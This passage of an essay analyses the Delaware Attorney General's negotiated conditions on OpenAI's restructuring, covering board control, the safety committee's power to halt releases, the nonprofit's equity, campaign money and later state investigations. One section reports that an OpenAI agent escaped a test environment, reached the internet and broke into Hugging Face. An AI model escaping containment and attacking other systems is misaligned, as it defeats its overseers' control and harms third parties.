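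But a charity can be very large and still have little influence over the company that makes it rich. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. He overstates this, since the board did dismiss Altman in 2023, though it could not keep him out. Jennings's praise for OpenAI's size does not address Weissman's criticism, but the commitments she obtained might, depending on how the nonprofit uses them.

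### "All of humanity"

Jennings first identified the beneficiaries in the October announcement. She wrote that Delaware law makes the Attorney General the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, "i.e., 'all of humanity' in the case of OpenAI." She took the phrase from OpenAI's mission.

This reading helps explain how she could write about a death in California and another case in Connecticut, although neither involved a Delaware consumer. If the beneficiaries are all of humanity, they include a teenager harmed anywhere.

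Her reading is also awkward because people want different things from AI, whereas patients want roughly the same thing from a hospital. Someone waiting for a new drug may want OpenAI to move quickly, while someone worried about losing control of AI may want it to stop. Jennings can say that she represents both, but that doesn't settle what she should do when they disagree. She put safety ahead of profit in her first aim, but said much less about how to weigh safety against the benefits of releasing the technology sooner.

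### Jennings and Bonta compared

Bonta was blunter than Jennings in September and briefer in October. In a separate statement alongside the joint letter, he said "Humanity includes children" and that "before we can even get to benefiting, we need to get to not harming," according to Townhall's *AGs Push OpenAI for Transparency, Child Safety After Tragic Death*. The joint letter contains nearly the same thought about benefiting and harming. Because his office may have drafted that passage, the letter is weaker evidence of Jennings's own thinking than the documents she signed alone.

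In October Bonta said he had secured "concessions," while Jennings mostly wrote of "commitments." The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists charitable assets first, then safety, then a promise that OpenAI would stay in California. Jennings put safety first and announced no similar promise for Delaware, although she called OpenAI a Delaware nonprofit corporation three times. She also referred to humanity, where Bonta promised to protect "the safety of all Californians." Jennings's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in 2026, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI that November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

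### A private negotiation

Jennings called the talks "long and intensive," but they took place in private. Both she and OpenAI had good reason to describe the result as a success and little reason to publicize what she asked for and did not get. It is therefore hard to tell from her press release how much she demanded.

A remark from Jennings's office suggests how much its public emphasis could differ from its private one. Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer there told the Financial Times that the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from the company's early years, was "one of the key concessions that we got." In the Charter, OpenAI promises that, under certain conditions, it will stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building artificial general intelligence and will help that rival instead. Jennings's announcement mentions the Charter in only one sentence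 and leaves out that promise.

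## What she required of OpenAI and what followed

Jennings negotiated in private, but enough of the result is public to check each term. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's announcement, her office coordinated with Bonta's and hired independent counsel and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Jennings's office had dozens of vacant attorney posts and could hardly have valued a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars by itself. The announcement does not give Moelis's conclusions.

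### A review without a judge

Jennings ended the review with a Statement of No Objection, saying she would not oppose the recapitalization, subject to commitments from OpenAI. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Governor's Office, 2025) calls this a settlement, but Jennings had not sued and no judge approved the terms.

Negotiating had advantages over going to court. Under *Oberly v. Kirby*, a judge would probably have deferred to OpenAI's directors. Jennings could also ask for things that a court was unlikely to order, such as seats on the nonprofit's board for people with no vote in the business.

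The drawback of OpenAI's commitments is that no court order backs them, so if the company breaks one, Jennings has to start a new case. In the duPont case, she could rely on an agreement that a court had approved in 1980. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covered the restructuring in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that both attorneys general made their consent depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

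Bonta signed his own contract with OpenAI. That contract, *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), addresses most of the same subjects as Jennings's list in more detail, so it helps explain how several of her terms work.

### Eight commitments and who can enforce them

Jennings's announcement lists eight commitments. Four mainly serve her first aim, putting safety ahead of profit. Three serve her second, keeping the nonprofit in control, and one serves her third, treating the nonprofit fairly.

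| Commitment | Main aim | Who can act first |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints PBC directors, and it can remove them | Control | The nonprofit's board |
| The PBC has the nonprofit's mission and follows the OpenAI Charter | Safety | The nonprofit's board, which can veto a change of mission |
| PBC directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Safety | The nonprofit's board, by removing directors |
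| The Safety and Security Committee stays in the nonprofit and can halt releases | Safety | The committee |
| The committee's chair stays off the PBC's board but sees its information | Safety | The chair and the nonprofit's board |
| The nonprofit can use the PBC's technology and staff | Fair treatment | The nonprofit's board |
| Within a year, two nonprofit directors serve outside the PBC's board | Control | The Attorney General |
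| The Attorney General gets advance notice of significant governance changes | Control | The Attorney General |

The nonprofit's board has to enforce most of these terms itself. The nonprofit holds a special class of PBC shares that lets it choose the PBC's directors. Under the California memorandum, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit keeps these powers only while it holds the special shares, and its board may decide to give them up.

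If the board neglects the mission, Jennings can sue its directors in the Court of Chancery. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete cites, thinks the directors' legal duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a lasting way to enforce it. But Jennings would first have to find out about the neglect, and a lawsuit is a slow response to a dangerous model.

Bonta has better tools than Jennings for monitoring OpenAI. OpenAI must give him 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a cut in the nonprofit's special rights. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and nonprofit directors twice a year. He can hire experts to review major transactions and bill the nonprofit, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears any dispute. Obsolete reports that both offices get the meetings and the 21 days'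 notice, but the memorandum grants them only to California's.

Jennings's announcement mentions none of this and does not specify how many days' notice she gets. Her Statement may go further, but if it does not, she accepted a weaker arrangement than Bonta did, even though her understaffed office had more need of experts paid for by OpenAI.

### The safety rule and the power to halt a release

Directors of an ordinary PBC weigh its public benefit against shareholders' returns. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's PBC directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the directors cannot drop it the way they could drop an internal policy.

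Suppose testers find that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, and fixing the model would take three months and cost $5 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh the risk against the $5 billion, but OpenAI's board has to ignore the money. It may still consider the people who would benefit from the model during those three months, because the mission is to benefit humanity. A board that wants to release a model can therefore usually find a permitted reason, and a judge would have trouble telling whether it was the real one. The rule also applies only once someone has decided that a question is about safety.

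The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Jennings did not create this power. The California Attorney General's Office traces the committee's authority to a September 2024 board resolution, shortly before Jennings began her review, and treats the power to halt releases as one the committee already had. The attorneys general made sure the committee stayed in the nonprofit and kept its power. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety matters.

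The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may attend every PBC board meeting and receives whatever its directors receive. Steven Adler, who once led safety work at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee should be more independent (Moore, 2026, *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*).

### What the nonprofit got for the profit caps

None of the eight commitments fixes how much of the business the nonprofit owns, although fair financial treatment was one of Jennings's three aims. The nonprofit's stake of about 26% was worth roughly $130 billion at the time, according to Obsolete. It will also receive an undisclosed amount of extra equity if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. In return, it gave up its claim to all profits above investors' caps.

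Whether that was a good trade depends on how well OpenAI does. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have collected only after investors had made enormous returns, so a 26% stake could easily be worth more than the old claim if OpenAI does well, though it is worth far less if OpenAI does extraordinarily well. Lovely uses economist Anton Korinek's assumptions to imagine OpenAI being worth $30.9 trillion. Most of that would have gone to the nonprofit under the caps, while 26% comes to about $8 trillion before any extra equity.

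Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, written in September 2025, sensibly proposes that the nonprofit get at least the difference between OpenAI's value with the caps and its value without them. OpenAI's estimated value had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in less than two years, and the group thought this was partly because investors expected the caps to go. The difference between the two values might have been more than the $100 billion then on offer.

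The final stake was larger, but Jennings's announcement doesn't include the valuation needed to apply the test. Bonta states in his memorandum that he relied on OpenAI's representations, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Moelis may have checked this thoroughly for Jennings, but the public has to take it on trust.

### Critics and defenders

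Public Citizen's main request was much more drastic. It urged both attorneys general to reject the plan, dissolve the nonprofit, and give its assets to independent charities. It called the nonprofit a "rubber stamp" for the business. If the attorneys general allowed the deal, Public Citizen wanted OpenAI to pay new charities instead of the existing nonprofit. The letter cites OpenAI's lobbying against state AI regulation and its choice of a BlackRock executive for the nonprofit's board as evidence that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its mission.

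New charities with their own directors would have removed the conflict of interest more completely than anything Jennings required. But OpenAI's board was unlikely to agree to be dissolved, so Jennings would have had to prove in court that the board had betrayed the charity.

Ten former OpenAI employees joined prominent academics in an open letter against the restructuring. According to Baker, they feared it would concentrate unprecedented power in a profit-making entity. The final deal partly meets their objection because the nonprofit kept formal control. Page Hedley, another former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases, but told Obsolete that the two boards were identical except for Kolter, which badly weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors.

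The argument resumed during Jennings's 2026 campaign, when Bensing said the new structure provides less safety than the old one and that Altman "did not do that to advance the public's interest." Jennings's campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, replied that the PBC's fiduciary duty guarantees safety and that a nonprofit still oversees the company. He told Baker that this would not have happened without Jennings.

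Bensing is right that the duty became narrower. Before 2025 the business had to put the mission first in everything, and now it must do so only on safety and security. Gramiak was instead comparing the deal with OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, and he can fairly credit Jennings with helping to stop that. But he exaggerates when he says the duty guarantees safety. It limits what directors may consider, and they can still make a bad decision in good faith.

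Delaware's leading Democrats praised the agreement on the day she announced it. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from Senator Chris Coons's office, calls Jennings "a powerful advocate for the public good" and welcomes a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests," although OpenAI's mission covers all of humanity. Coons and Governor Meyer were both pleased that OpenAI's legal home was Delaware. Their praise is weak evidence that the terms were good, because Delaware competes for incorporations.

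Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, attacked the attorneys general of Delaware and California for a "hastily arranged deal," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). Jennings had spent more than a year on the deal, and the California Department of Justice says the investigation took a year and a half.

### AI money in the 2026 race

In August 2026, a group called The Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 advertising campaign for Jennings. Her own campaign had spent or saved about $475,000 that year, and Bensing's about $125,000. Baker traced the money to Public First Action, a national group that had just given the fund $525,000. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported giving it $40 million since February. The ads promoted Jennings's lawsuits against Trump and apparently never mentioned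 AI.

Bensing told supporters that the ads showed Jennings "cozying up" to companies she should regulate. Gramiak called this "cornball rhetoric" and said the fund, "a pro-regulation group," probably liked her support for guardrails on AI. Anthropic said its donations pay for education and policy advocacy and cannot be used to influence elections. Bensing asked why, in that case, Anthropic had not given the money to a nonprofit that stays out of politics. The question is fair, but the answer would not show that Jennings did anything for Anthropic.

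The ads ran about ten months after the OpenAI deal and were funded by money linked to a competitor, so they are poor evidence that OpenAI bought lenient treatment. But OpenAI can now suggest that any action Jennings takes against it helps a rival that helped her.

OpenAI also donated $75,000 to the Democratic Attorneys General Association, the party's national campaign committee for attorneys general, in April 2025, while Jennings and Bonta were reviewing its plans. It gave the Republican equivalent the same amount a month later and the Democratic group another $125,000 in March 2026, according to Moore. Moore does not connect these donations to Jennings's campaign or to her decision.

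Michael Houghton, a Wilmington attorney and a friend of Jennings for more than 25 years, had worked for OpenAI. He gave $246,000 to a political committee called Justice For All, which he told Baker was spending about $150,000 to support her. He described his work for OpenAI as limited and said he had no part in its negotiations with Jennings. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any related entity had given to the committee.

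### The promise of a second director

OpenAI promised Jennings that by October 28, 2026, the nonprofit would have two directors who were not on the PBC's board. Kolter was already one. OpenAI met the deadline about seven weeks early, on September 9, when the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano also joined the Safety and Security Committee and is only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

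The campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. The nonprofit's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board, including two finance executives who joined both in July 2026. To remove a PBC director for ignoring safety, the nonprofit needs votes from people who serve with that director on the PBC's board. Jennings could have asked for a majority of the nonprofit's directors to be people who don't sit on the PBC's board, and she may have done so and failed to get it.

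*OpenAI Report Card* also claims, incorrectly, that the California memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly. The closest term entitles the nonprofit to reasonable help from the PBC's employees. Jennings's list does not require the committee to have its own staff either, which is a serious gap because a few part-time directors cannot test OpenAI's models themselves.

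The website's other main complaint is about directors' private interests. About two months after the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another board member, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. A personal stake does not by itself make a contract unfair, but insiders' profits strengthen an attorney general's case under *Oberly*, so Jennings has good reason to examine contracts like this one.

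### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment, reached the internet and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). The committee's power to halt releases was of little use because the harm happened during testing, but its authority over safety practices in "model development" did apply. Jennings could reasonably ask what the committee knew about these tests and whether it had demanded better containment.

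Other states acted publicly first. On August 4, Iowa led a group that told OpenAI to preserve its records for possible litigation. Forkast lists 16 states, not including Delaware. The group's attorneys general were Republicans, whereas Jennings usually joins Democratic coalitions. The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued a subpoena later that month. Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

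On November 2, Baker reported that Jennings's office had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The report came more than three months after the break-in and the day before the general election. Her office may have served the subpoena earlier or questioned OpenAI informally first. Still, she had obtained specific promises about safety and had more reason than most attorneys general to move quickly.

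An investigative subpoena demands information but does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Alabama relied on consumer-protection law, but if Jennings is using her authority over charities, she can also ask what the nonprofit's directors and the safety committee knew.

Delaware may also be part of an earlier investigation. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). New York's Letitia James led the coalition. OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). Delaware was probably a member, since so few states stayed out, but this is unconfirmed.

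Bonta went further than Jennings by suing OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face incident (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). His claims of public nuisance and deception do not depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose. To bring a suit based on that purpose, he or Jennings would need internal OpenAI minutes, emails and test reports, which they can subpoena.
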